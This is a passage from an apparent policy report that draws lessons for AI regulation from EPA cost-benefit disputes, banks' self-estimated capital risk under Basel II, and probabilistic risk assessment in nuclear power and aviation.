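A cost-benefit analysis clearly led to a stricter limit on lead in petrol in 1985. Refiners added lead to improve engine performance, but it harmed children's brains. The EPA had already limited its use, and officials considered relaxing those limits early in the Reagan administration. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), by Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues at the EPA, then estimated the effects of removing over 90% of the remaining lead.

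| Effect in 1986 | Value in 1983 dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Lower blood pressure in adults | $5,897 million |
| Less vehicle maintenance | $914 million |
| Better health and learning in children | $600 million |
| Less of other pollutants | $222 million |
| Better fuel economy | $187 million |
| Total benefits | $7,820 million |
| Cost to refiners | $608 million |

The agency proposed the change in August 1984 and adopted it seven months later. The limit fell from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. The estimate of the benefits from lower blood pressure relied on new research and was the most uncertain, but the other benefits alone were three times the cost.

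However, the lead rule may not be a good guide to harder cases. Maintenance and fuel savings came to $1.1 billion, nearly twice the cost to refiners. The rule would have passed a cost-benefit test even if the EPA had valued children's health at nothing. Few AI safety rules are likely to save users money in this way.

The analysis also depended on evidence that an earlier, more precautionary rule had helped to produce. The EPA first ordered refiners to cut lead in 1973, when the evidence that leaded petrol caused harm was much weaker. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA could act on a danger without proof of actual harm. As refiners used less lead, a national health survey found that the amount in Americans' blood fell too, which gave Schwartz and colleagues much better evidence than officials had in 1973. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey argued in *Applying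 Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (2005) that a cost-benefit test would probably not have supported the early limits. They are probably right, but the 1985 analysis still mattered because it led the EPA to make a weak limit far stricter under a president who opposed much environmental regulation.

### Air pollution limits that ignore cost

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits for common pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the EPA tightened its limit for ozone and set its first limit for fine particles, the smallest particles in soot. Industry groups argued that it should have considered the cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets these limits. Companies can still argue about cost when states decide how to meet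 the limits.

The lawsuits over the 1997 limits lasted until 2002, so a law that excludes costs doesn't guarantee quick rules either. The companies made other arguments, including that Congress had given the EPA too much discretion.

Courts still rely on *Whitman*. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9, according to Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*. After the change of president, the EPA stopped defending the rule and asked the court to cancel it, partly because the agency's former leaders had not considered costs. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit judges unanimously refused in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether the EPA may consider costs when it revises a limit early.

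The EPA's argument is odd, because the rule would easily have passed a cost-benefit test. When the EPA adopted the rule, it estimated benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032, mostly from preventing early deaths, and costs of about $590 million. Even the low estimate of benefits was 37 times the costs. An opponent who wanted the rule to fail the test would have to lower the estimated benefits or leave some of them out.

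### The EPA stops putting a money value on health

In January 2026 the EPA stopped giving a money value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, after doing so for decades (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). In a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, it left out these values but still calculated what companies would pay. The EPA argued that earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, and it presented the change as temporary while it improves its methods.

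In Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*, an EPA spokesperson defended the decision not to put a dollar value on health effects: "Not monetizing does not equal not considering". That may be true of the national limits, which the law requires the EPA to base on health alone. It is much less convincing for rules such as the one on turbines, where the law requires the EPA to consider costs, because officials then compare a precise cost figure with a paragraph of text about asthma and heart disease.

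The EPA is right that the old estimates were uncertain, since they depended on how many deaths a small change in pollution causes and on the value of preventing each one. But the agency could have published a wider range instead of leaving out the benefit. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the 2024 limit would need to prevent 59 deaths a year to justify its earlier estimated cost of $590 million. The EPA had expected it to prevent up to 4,500. That estimate would have to be about 75 times too high before the rule's cost exceeded its benefit, which readers can't see when the benefit is left out.

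Heinzerling and Ackerman warned about this problem, but here an agency created it by quantifying less. A government that wants weaker rules can require a number that officials can't produce, or it can stop producing one that supports a stricter rule. Abolishing quantification would not protect a safety rule from the second tactic.

When a cost-benefit analysis leaves out a harm, outsiders can sometimes estimate it. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants would do about $780 billion of harm, on top of the harm to the climate. The researchers could calculate this because scientists have measured air pollution and its effects for decades and published the data. If an AI developer left a risk out of its calculations, outsiders would have much more trouble estimating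 it, since the developer holds most of the test results.

### How often the analysis is wrong, and how often it matters

Famous court cases are a poor sample, because lawyers fight hardest over unusual rules. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) covers a broader group, comparing the original cost forecasts for 28 rules with later checks of what they cost. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

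Overestimates of a rule's total cost are weaker evidence than they seem that cost-benefit tests are biased against regulation. For EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of cost per unit, such as the price of cleaning up one ton of pollution, were often accurate, and the wrong ones were about as likely to be too low as too high. Most of the error in the totals arose because the rules had less effect than the agencies expected.

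Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a $1 million filter, for a total of $1 billion. Only 600 do, because some were already clean and others ignore the rule. The agency has overestimated the total cost by $400 million, but it has also overestimated how much pollution the rule would remove. Harrington and colleagues therefore warn that forecasts of benefits may be too high as well. The cost per unit was consistently lower than forecast only for rules that gave companies a financial incentive to cut pollution and let them choose how. This was often because companies found cheaper methods. A limit on AI risk that lets developers choose their safeguards might have a similar advantage.

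The study covers only 28 rules, so it can't settle much. It also couldn't include rules that agencies dropped because the forecast cost looked too high, which is where biased forecasts would do the most damage.

In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008), Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock concluded that much of the economic analysis of regulations falls short of basic standards and that there is little evidence that it has substantially improved decisions. This fits the finding from the previous section that only 37 of 167 major rules had numbers for at least some costs and some benefits.

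If cost-benefit analysis rarely changes decisions, it has probably not weakened most safety rules, or improved them. But a few cases can still weaken regulation a great deal. A single ruling on asbestos stopped the EPA from seeking chemical bans for about 25 years.

### Which features of the law decided the outcome

The cases suggest that the wording of a statute mattered more than whether the agency did a cost-benefit analysis.

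| Case | What the law asked of the agency | Result | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benzene | Show a significant risk | Agency lost, then adopted the same limit | 9 years |
| Cotton dust | Show a significant risk and a feasible limit | Agency won | 3 years in court |
| Asbestos | Show that nothing milder would do | Agency lost | 33 years from the ruling to a new ban |
| Company elections | Consider economic effects | Agency lost | Never reissued |
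| Lead, 1985 | Set a limit under existing powers | Much stricter limit | 7 months from proposal to rule |
| Ozone and fine particles, 1997 | Protect health, ignoring cost | Agency won | 5 years in court |

The EPA's ability to act under uncertainty depends heavily on how a law words the conditions for action. A law on cleaning up polluted land lets the EPA designate a substance as hazardous if it "may present substantial danger" when released. In 2024 the EPA designated PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, under this law. Business groups argued for a stricter reading, citing, among other things, numerical criteria that the EPA had proposed in 1983 but never adopted. The D.C. Circuit (2026) ruled in August that "may" covers a risk that is scientifically possible, and that demanding absolute certainty about every release would have made the law unworkable. It added that the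 danger must still be "serious and real, not hypothesized".

The groups also argued that the EPA's final cost-benefit analysis differed too much from the draft. During the consultation, they had asked for more numbers, and the EPA had added some. It had raised its upper estimate for the annual cost of reporting spills from $370,000 to $1.63 million after they objected that the first figure was unrealistic. The court rejected their argument because consultations are meant to let agencies learn from comments.

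Three weeks after that ruling, the EPA lost the methylene chloride case. One law required a finding that a substance may be dangerous, while the other required substantial evidence of an unreasonable risk. This difference in wording can't fully explain the outcomes, because the chemicals and the judges also differed. But for AI, where experts may disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of a catastrophe, the first wording would leave regulators much more room to act.

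The benzene and asbestos rules each failed because the agency had not supplied the required analysis, and the existing situation continued while the agency decided whether to try again. The companies had no reason to speed up the analysis. If a product had to stay off the market until the analysis was finished, its maker would want it done quickly. A legislature that requires a risk estimate can therefore get very different results depending on what happens until the estimate is finished.

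None of this shows how often a cost-benefit test makes an agency give up before it proposes anything. To find out, researchers would need the drafts agencies wrote before their economists saw them, including abandoned ones. Researchers could then count how many drafts became stricter or weaker, and check some of the forecasts against what happened.

Researchers could also compare how strictly the EPA treated similar chemicals before and after Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. They could do the same for independent agencies before and after February 2025, when the White House began to review their rules. The second comparison will be hard to interpret because the same administration also capped regulatory costs and wanted fewer rules anyway.

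## Whether banks understated risk when their own models set their capital

Banks are a closer parallel to AI developers than the American court cases, which were mostly about government agencies' estimates, because since 2007 many large banks have supplied the main figure used to calculate their own capital requirements. Researchers who compared those figures with what borrowers later did found that German banks had understated the risk, apparently most where doing so saved them the most capital.

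### Bank capital and the probability of default

A bank that lends €100 might take €92 from depositors and €8 from its shareholders. The €8 is the bank's capital. If the borrower repays only €95, the shareholders lose €5 and the depositors lose nothing. If the borrower repays €90, the capital is gone and the bank is €2 short of what it owes its depositors.

Bank shareholders tend to prefer less capital than is good for everyone else, because they keep the profits from lending while deposit insurance or a government rescue may cover part of the losses. Governments therefore set a minimum, based on standards from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors.

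The committee's first standard, Basel I (1988), gave each broad type of asset a fixed risk weight. Required capital was the loan amount times the weight times 8%. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 of capital per €100 lent, whether the borrower was an established manufacturer or close to bankruptcy. A bank could earn more interest on the same capital by lending to the riskier borrower.

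Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks replace the fixed weight with one based on their own models. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and the committee's formula converts that probability into a risk weight. Under an advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose after a default. Supervisors must approve the models, and a large bank may have more than 100 of them.

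The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) lists risk weights for a standard corporate loan. At a default probability of 1%, the risk weight is 92.32%, so a bank needs 100 × 0.9232 × 0.08, or €7.39, of capital per €100 lent. At 0.5%, the risk weight is 69.61% and the capital is €5.57. A bank with €100 million of capital could therefore lend about €1.35 billion if it estimated the default probability at 1%, and €1.80 billion if it estimated 0.5%.

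| Estimated chance of default in a year | Risk weight | Capital per €100 lent | Capital saved by halving the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 114.86% | €9.19 | 20% |
| 1% | 92.32% | €7.39 | 25% |
| 0.5% | 69.61% | €5.57 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 29.65% | €2.37 | 34% |

Halving the estimate saves the largest share of capital on the safest borrowers. These borrowers rarely default, so a supervisor would also take the longest to notice that the estimate was too low.

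### What the German loan register showed

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines loans of at least €1.5 million in the German central bank's credit register from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, the 45 that adopted internal models were the largest and accounted for about half of the loans.

The banks couldn't switch all their loans at once. Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, required a bank to have used each model internally for at least three years, and had more applications than they could examine at the same time. For several years, a bank's own estimates set the capital for some of its loans, while the rest still had the fixed weight. The bank reported default probabilities for both groups because it needed them to get the remaining models approved.

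| Year | Predicted defaults, estimate sets capital | Actual defaults | Predicted defaults, fixed weight | Actual defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

Where the estimates set capital, the banks predicted too few defaults every year. The same banks' estimates that did not set capital were nearly right in 2008 and then somewhat too pessimistic, as one would expect during a recovery. An earlier working paper by Behn and colleagues put the shortfall in predicted defaults at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, compared with a range of 0.3 points in 2010 to 1.5 in 2008 in the yearly figures above.

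The two groups of loans may have gone to different kinds of firm, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that had loans from two of the 45 banks in the same year, one under an approved model and one under a model still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the firm's chance of default, since a German firm that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. The estimate that set capital was 22% to 29% lower than the one that didn't. For a loan with the median estimate of 0.38%, correcting the difference would raise the capital from €5.19 per €100 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

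They also calculated how much capital the banks would have needed if the formula had used actual default rates.

| Bank's estimate of default | Unsecured loans | Capital required | Capital at actual default rates | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.12% | €580 billion | €10.8 billion | €35.1 billion | 226% |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | €147 billion | €5.8 billion | €11.5 billion | 100% |
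| 0.39% to 1.14% | €121 billion | €8.0 billion | €11.4 billion | 42% |
| Over 1.14% | €156 billion | €21.1 billion | €22.3 billion | 6% |
| All | €1,003 billion | €45.6 billion | €80.3 billion | 76% |

The €34.7 billion shortfall is a rough estimate and probably too high. Behn and colleagues applied the formula to each group's average default rate. Because required capital rises more slowly as risk increases, this overstates the requirement if a group mixes very safe firms with much riskier ones. Still, most of the shortfall came from loans that the banks had rated safest.

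The reform was meant to make banking safer, but it helped the large banks, whose failure would do the most damage. After it, the 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, which were on average a hundredth of their size and mostly couldn't justify the cost of getting models approved. The 45 also paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders during the study period, while the smaller banks kept all their profits and raised new capital.

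### Strategy or honest error

Only the estimates that set capital were too low, although both groups of loans were affected by the financial crisis at the start of the study period, when many honest forecasts were too optimistic. Supervisors had also approved the better models first, and those models were slightly better at predicting which borrowers would default. The banks could therefore rank borrowers well while still underestimating their average probability of default.

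If the banks were acting strategically, they should have understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. In the comparison of loans to the same firm, the estimate used to set capital was about 30% lower for the safer half of firms and about 12% lower for the riskier half. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm in the same year, by about 2% for each percentage point of difference in their capital ratios. So did banks that earned most of their income from lending.

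Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, defaults were about nine times as common as predicted, while in the riskiest quarter they were only 1.2 times as common. This difference is less convincing evidence than it looks, because even honest forecasts would show some of this pattern. The loans with the lowest estimates include many whose estimates are low only because of random error. But random error alone would also have made the highest estimates too pessimistic, and those were too optimistic as well.

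The timing also suggests that incentives mattered. For loans under approved models, banks' estimates understated defaults by more if the loan was made in the year after the reform than in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Loans with a fixed weight showed no such change. Estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when a portfolio switched to an internal model, perhaps because supervisors would have noticed. Behn and colleagues suspect that banks instead left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's managers, when they built the models.

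The banks may have known about the extra risk, because they charged higher interest on loans under approved models. Rates averaged 8.8% on these loans and 7.9% on the others, and the difference persisted when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same firm. But the register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from company accounts, and the same-firm comparison uses fewer than 1,700 observations. The evidence that banks knew they were understating risk is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they understated it.

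Estimates can also be too low even if nobody lowers them on purpose. Suppose several honest banks assess a firm and one bank's model is too optimistic. That bank needs less capital for the loan, so it can offer a better rate and make the loan, and the register then contains only its estimate. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, though the higher interest rates are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The same thing could happen with AI. If several developers could build a dangerous model and each relies on its own estimate of the risk, the developer with the lowest estimate will probably release one first.

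Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They also doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, since banks would have changed their behaviour to suit those models too. Supervisors may have missed the problem because they were too close to the banks, or because they had too little data, since they examined one model at a time while the researchers could pool them all.

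### American loans and trading desks

Banks in the United States behaved similarly. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk on the same loan than banks with more capital did, especially if the loan was large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. Their risk estimates also explained interest rates less well, which suggests that the estimates left out information lenders used to set those rates.

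In an earlier version of their paper, Plosser and Santos found that banks' estimates of default probability could differ by as much as 1 percentage point across a whole portfolio. In the Basel table, a difference of that size, from 1% to 2%, raises required capital by €1.80 per €100 lent.

Trading risk is easier to check, because a trading desk makes or loses money every day. Banks report a figure called value at risk, often the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the bank's model is accurate, losses should exceed this figure about 0.63 times a quarter on average.

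Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. Breaches averaged 0.09 a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The average for the whole period was 0.54, which looks excellent, so a supervisor who looked only at that number would have missed that the models failed during the crisis, when banks most needed the capital.

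The crisis alone would explain a general rise in breaches, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with other banks in the same quarter and with its own past record. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical change in their data, it had on average 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The number of breaches should not depend on how risky a bank's trades are, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk. Some banks' models may have become less accurate just as their capital fell, but Begley and colleagues found further evidence against this explanation in the way regulators penalise breaches.

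### The London Whale

In early 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, where the trader nicknamed the "London Whale" worked, held enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. In January, the unit's value at risk exceeded its limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit, and at the end of the month it introduced a new model that cut the unit's measured risk roughly in half. The unit was back under its limit without having sold anything, and its traders then added to their positions.

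On 10 May, chief executive Jamie Dimon announced a loss of about $2 billion. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that he also disclosed the unit's use of a new method for calculating value at risk in the first quarter. When the bank went back to the old model, the unit's average value at risk for that quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million. The loss eventually reached about $6.2 billion.

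Because of a spreadsheet error, the new model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. This may have been an honest mistake, but the unit was over its risk limit and wanted the model approved quickly, so its staff had little reason to question a result that solved their problem. If the mistake had doubled the measured risk, someone would probably have found it within days.

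*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) treats the case as a good illustration of how people use risk models strategically. JPMorgan's position was also close to an AI developer's. It set the limit and chose the method for deciding whether the unit was over it, much as a developer's safety framework contains both its thresholds and the tests for them.

### The defence of internal models

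Internal models correct a flaw in fixed weights, which ignore differences in risk between firms. Under Basel I, a bank needed €8 of capital per €100 lent to a firm, whether the firm's chance of default was 0.1% or 5%. Basel II's formula requires €2.37 for the safer firm and €11.99 for the riskier one, which gives the bank a reason to prefer the safer borrower. German banks with internal models responded as intended, increasing their lending most to firms with low estimated risk, but these were also the firms whose risk they understated most.

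A bank that lends to large exporters should have lower risk weights than one that lends to restaurants, so differences between banks are not in themselves suspicious. A lower requirement is not always a sign of manipulation either, because regulators designed the formula to require slightly less capital to compensate banks for the cost of building the models. The formula would have lowered the average weight on the German loans still under the old rules from 61.6% to 59.0%. But the average on loans under approved models was 49.0%, even though more of them defaulted.

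Even a biased model might be better for the economy than a fixed weight if it directs credit to better borrowers. Behn and colleagues accept this possibility and make no claim about whether the reform did more good than harm. Their narrower finding is that banks held less capital than regulators had intended, which matters to anyone who relies on the estimates.

### Penalties for bad forecasts

Regulators have tried to keep internal models while limiting what a bank can gain from a low estimate. For trading risk, they use backtesting. Under the rules that Begley and colleagues studied, a bank's required capital was three times its ten-day value at risk. The multiplier rose if the bank had five or more breaches in a year, and it reached four at ten.

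Suppose a bank's true value at risk is €100 million, so it should hold €300 million in capital, but it reports €75 million and holds only €225 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about ten breaches in a year of 250 trading days. The multiplier then rises from three to four, and the bank has to hold €300 million, the same amount an honest report would have required. The higher multiplier ends the saving but doesn't punish the bank for the year in which it held too little. If the bank reported €50 million, even the highest multiplier would require it to hold only €200 million, but it would have about 30 breaches and the supervisor would probably withdraw approval for the model.

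A bank short of capital may willingly accept this bargain, because it saves capital now and may be able to raise more on better terms later. Begley and colleagues found that banks just over the five-breach line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Model quality is unlikely to change that sharply between four breaches and five, but a bank's incentives change once it crosses the line, because it already faces much of the closer supervision that breaches bring and has less to lose from another.

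Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, also concluded that the penalties are too weak. Among 17 banks observed from 2002 to 2019, those that had understated risk more often were less likely to report switching to a model that would require more capital. After the United States changed its rules in 2013 to measure trading risk better, American banks reported 35% less risk and understated it 50% more, the opposite of what regulators wanted. However, the sample is small, and other things changed too.

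Basel III, the reforms that followed the financial crisis, halves the maximum addition to the multiplier, as Sizova warns. It also halves the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so the largest penalty is still a third of the basic requirement.

Supervisors do impose these penalties. According to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, the Federal Reserve made JPMorgan hold billions of dollars more in capital after the market turmoil of spring 2025.

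Backtesting works much less well for loans, because each borrower provides only one result a year and most don't default. Suppose a bank has 100 loans that default independently of each other. The chance of seeing no defaults in a year is 37% if each loan's true probability of default is 1%, and 61% if it is 0.5%. A supervisor who sees no defaults that year therefore learns little about which probability is right. For this reason, Colliard considers credit models extremely difficult to backtest.

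Colliard's theoretical work also identifies a limit to penalties. If an optimistic model and a cautious one differ only in the probability they assign to a huge loss, nobody can tell them apart until one happens. By then the bank has failed, and the regulator can't punish it. An AI developer that caused a catastrophe might likewise be unable to pay for the damage.

### Limits that a low estimate cannot change

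The leverage ratio is a minimum amount of capital relative to a bank's total assets, whatever their risk. Basel III sets it at 3%. The output floor, also part of Basel III, prevents internal models from reducing a bank's total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

The table below shows both limits for a bank that holds only company loans with a standard weight of 100%, keeping Basel II's formula for simplicity.

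| Bank's estimate of default | Capital per €100, model alone | With the leverage ratio | With the output floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | €7.39 | €7.39 | €7.39 |
| 0.5% | €5.57 | €5.57 | €5.80 |
| 0.1% | €2.37 | €3.00 | €5.80 |
| 0.03% | €1.16 | €3.00 | €5.80 |

If the true probability of default is 1%, a bank that reports 0.1% needs €5.02 less capital per €100 with the model alone, €4.39 less with the leverage ratio and €1.59 less with the output floor. But the floor also removes most of the benefit of accurately reporting that borrowers are safe. A bank whose borrowers have a 0.1% chance of default needs as much capital as one whose borrowers have a 0.5% chance, which partly restores the problem that Basel II was meant to solve. Banks also have more room to understate risk than the table suggests, because the floor applies to the total, so a portfolio with high risk weights can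 offset one with low weights.

Colliard argues that a leverage ratio can even encourage banks to understate risk. The ratio forces safe banks to lend less, which raises interest rates, and riskier banks then gain more from using an optimistic model to expand their own lending. This prediction is theoretical and assumes that banks choose their models strategically. If low risk estimates come from honest mistakes, a leverage ratio is a sensible protection.

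The leverage ratio also makes safe assets expensive to hold, since a government bond requires as much capital as a risky loan. American regulators have loosened their version for the largest banks. In October 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks were using the extra room to buy more US government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). The change may help the bond market, but it weakens a limit that doesn't depend on risk estimates.

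The output floor is too new to judge. The EU began phasing it in at 50% in 2025, raised it to 55% for 2026 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions lasting longer. The UK plans to start in January 2027 and also reach 72.5% in 2030. Supervisors have also examined banks' models more closely. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. The Basel Committee (2022) also bars a bank with several rating systems from assigning borrowers to whichever one minimises its capital requirement.

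The United States already has a stricter limit than the 72.5% floor. Its largest banks must calculate their capital requirements with both the standard weights and their own models, then use the more demanding result, as Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains. A low estimate from a bank's own models therefore can't reduce its requirement below the standard one.

In March 2026, American regulators proposed replacing the two calculations with a single standardised one for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). The proposal would eliminate internal models for credit risk and for operational risk, such as fraud. Banks could still use them for trading risk, but only with approval for each trading desk (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). On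 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules.

Capital rules do not necessarily become stricter when banks stop estimating their own risk. The regulators expect total capital in the banking system to "modestly decrease" under their proposals, according to Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame Take Two*. Standard risk weights protect the public from a bank's optimistic estimates, but regulators can still set those weights too low.

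### Where the comparison with AI fails

The German study covered about 238,000 yearly observations of loans under approved models, and about 6,000 of them ended in default. That record let Behn and colleagues show that the estimates were too low. Nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes, so a developer could understate the risk as much as the German banks did and no one could prove it from outcomes.

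AI regulation also has no counterpart to the standard risk weight. A bank supervisor who distrusts an internal model can fall back on a crude but usable default of €8 of capital per €100 lent. An AI regulator would have to create such a default before it could set a minimum for a developer's risk estimate. German supervisors could also require a bank to use a model internally for three years before they approved it, but a frontier AI model may be obsolete long before then.

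Banks and AI developers also have different incentives. Every small reduction in a bank's default estimate reduces the capital it must hold. An AI developer may gain nothing from a slightly lower risk estimate unless it brings the model under a threshold, which may spare the developer months of delay. Understated results would therefore be most likely to fall just below thresholds. A single such result, like Claude Opus 4.5's score of 1.97 against Anthropic's warning level of 2, doesn't prove understatement, but regulators should worry if many developers' results fell just short. Developers also have a reason to advertise how capable their models are, whereas a bank gains nothing by exaggerating its borrowers' chance of default.

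A regulator could still copy the comparison that revealed bias in the banks' estimates. Plosser and Santos compared estimates of the same loan from banks with different incentives, so they did not need to wait for defaults. Teams working for an AI developer and teams with no stake in a model's release could likewise estimate the model's risk from the same evidence. If the developer's teams repeatedly gave lower figures, the regulator would have evidence of bias, although it still wouldn't know the true risk.

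## Whether calculated risk proved reliable in nuclear power and aviation

German researchers could check banks' estimates against thousands of defaults, but nuclear and aviation engineers estimate the chance of disasters that may never happen to a given plant or type of aircraft. That is closer to the problem AI developers face, and Ziosi and colleagues cite AI risk methods adapted from both industries. Nuclear engineers' estimates of how often a reactor core would melt were somewhat optimistic and much less certain than the engineers claimed. In aviation, the worst recent failure came from an assumption about pilots that no one had tested by calculation.

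### The limits

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours, so engineers calculate the likely rate of such failures from the failure rates of parts.

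The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the limit to rough assumptions that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at one per million flight-hours and guessed that system failures caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of one per ten million flight-hours for all system failures combined. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the target, or one per billion flight-hours. An aircraft with 1,000 possible catastrophic failures could meet every individual limit and still exceed the overall target tenfold.

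The FAA does not rely on calculated probabilities alone. A manufacturer must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. For some equipment, such as emergency lighting, the FAA could not define realistic scenarios for calculating a probability, so it requires specific design features or reliability tests instead.

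Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets two targets for each type of risk, one stricter than the other. For someone living near a nuclear site, the yearly risk of death from an accident there should be below one in 10,000 and ideally below one in a million. For an accident that kills 100 or more people, the figures are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Meeting the looser target isn't enough, because British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An operator must therefore still add a cheap safeguard even if it estimates that the risk is low.

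### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers use two kinds of diagram to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the core melts if emergency cooling then fails. Cooling fails only if both of its pumps fail, and each fails one time in ten. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 100, and the core melts once in 100,000 years. But if they share a power supply that fails one time in 50, cooling fails about three times in 100, and the core is about three times as likely to melt. Engineers can easily miss this kind of shared fault, which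 causes what they call a common-cause failure.

The US Atomic Energy Commission began the first full study of this kind in 1972, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A later head of the US nuclear regulator told Congress that one purpose was to advise it on extending a law that limits nuclear companies' liability for accidents (Hendrie, 1979). The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, the official who met Rasmussen to plan the work, liked the method but wondered whether the agency dared to attempt it yet.

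The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years. It estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of about five either way. It also estimated that 100 reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people once in a million years, about as often as a meteor would kill that many Americans. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, not later cancers. The NRC, which had just taken over as regulator, announced that the risk was very low compared with other risks.

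After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not review them properly.

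The industry's experts partly agreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by a consultancy, concluded that the study had probably overstated the risk by a factor of 12 but had made its error bars 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981) reports a milder industry view that the study had perhaps understated the uncertainty, but not necessarily "greatly".

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable. It still wanted its staff to use the method more widely. Staff could use it to compare designs or rank the causes of accidents, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision. The distinction was sensible because an error that affects two designs equally will distort both totals without changing which design appears safer.

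### What the accidents showed

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The table compares the study's estimate with the accidents that followed, using approximate counts of reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year).

| Record | Reactor-years | Melts expected at one in 20,000 | Reactors that melted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, until the 1975 study | 200 | 0.01 | 0 |
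| US, until Three Mile Island | 400 | 0.02 | 1 |
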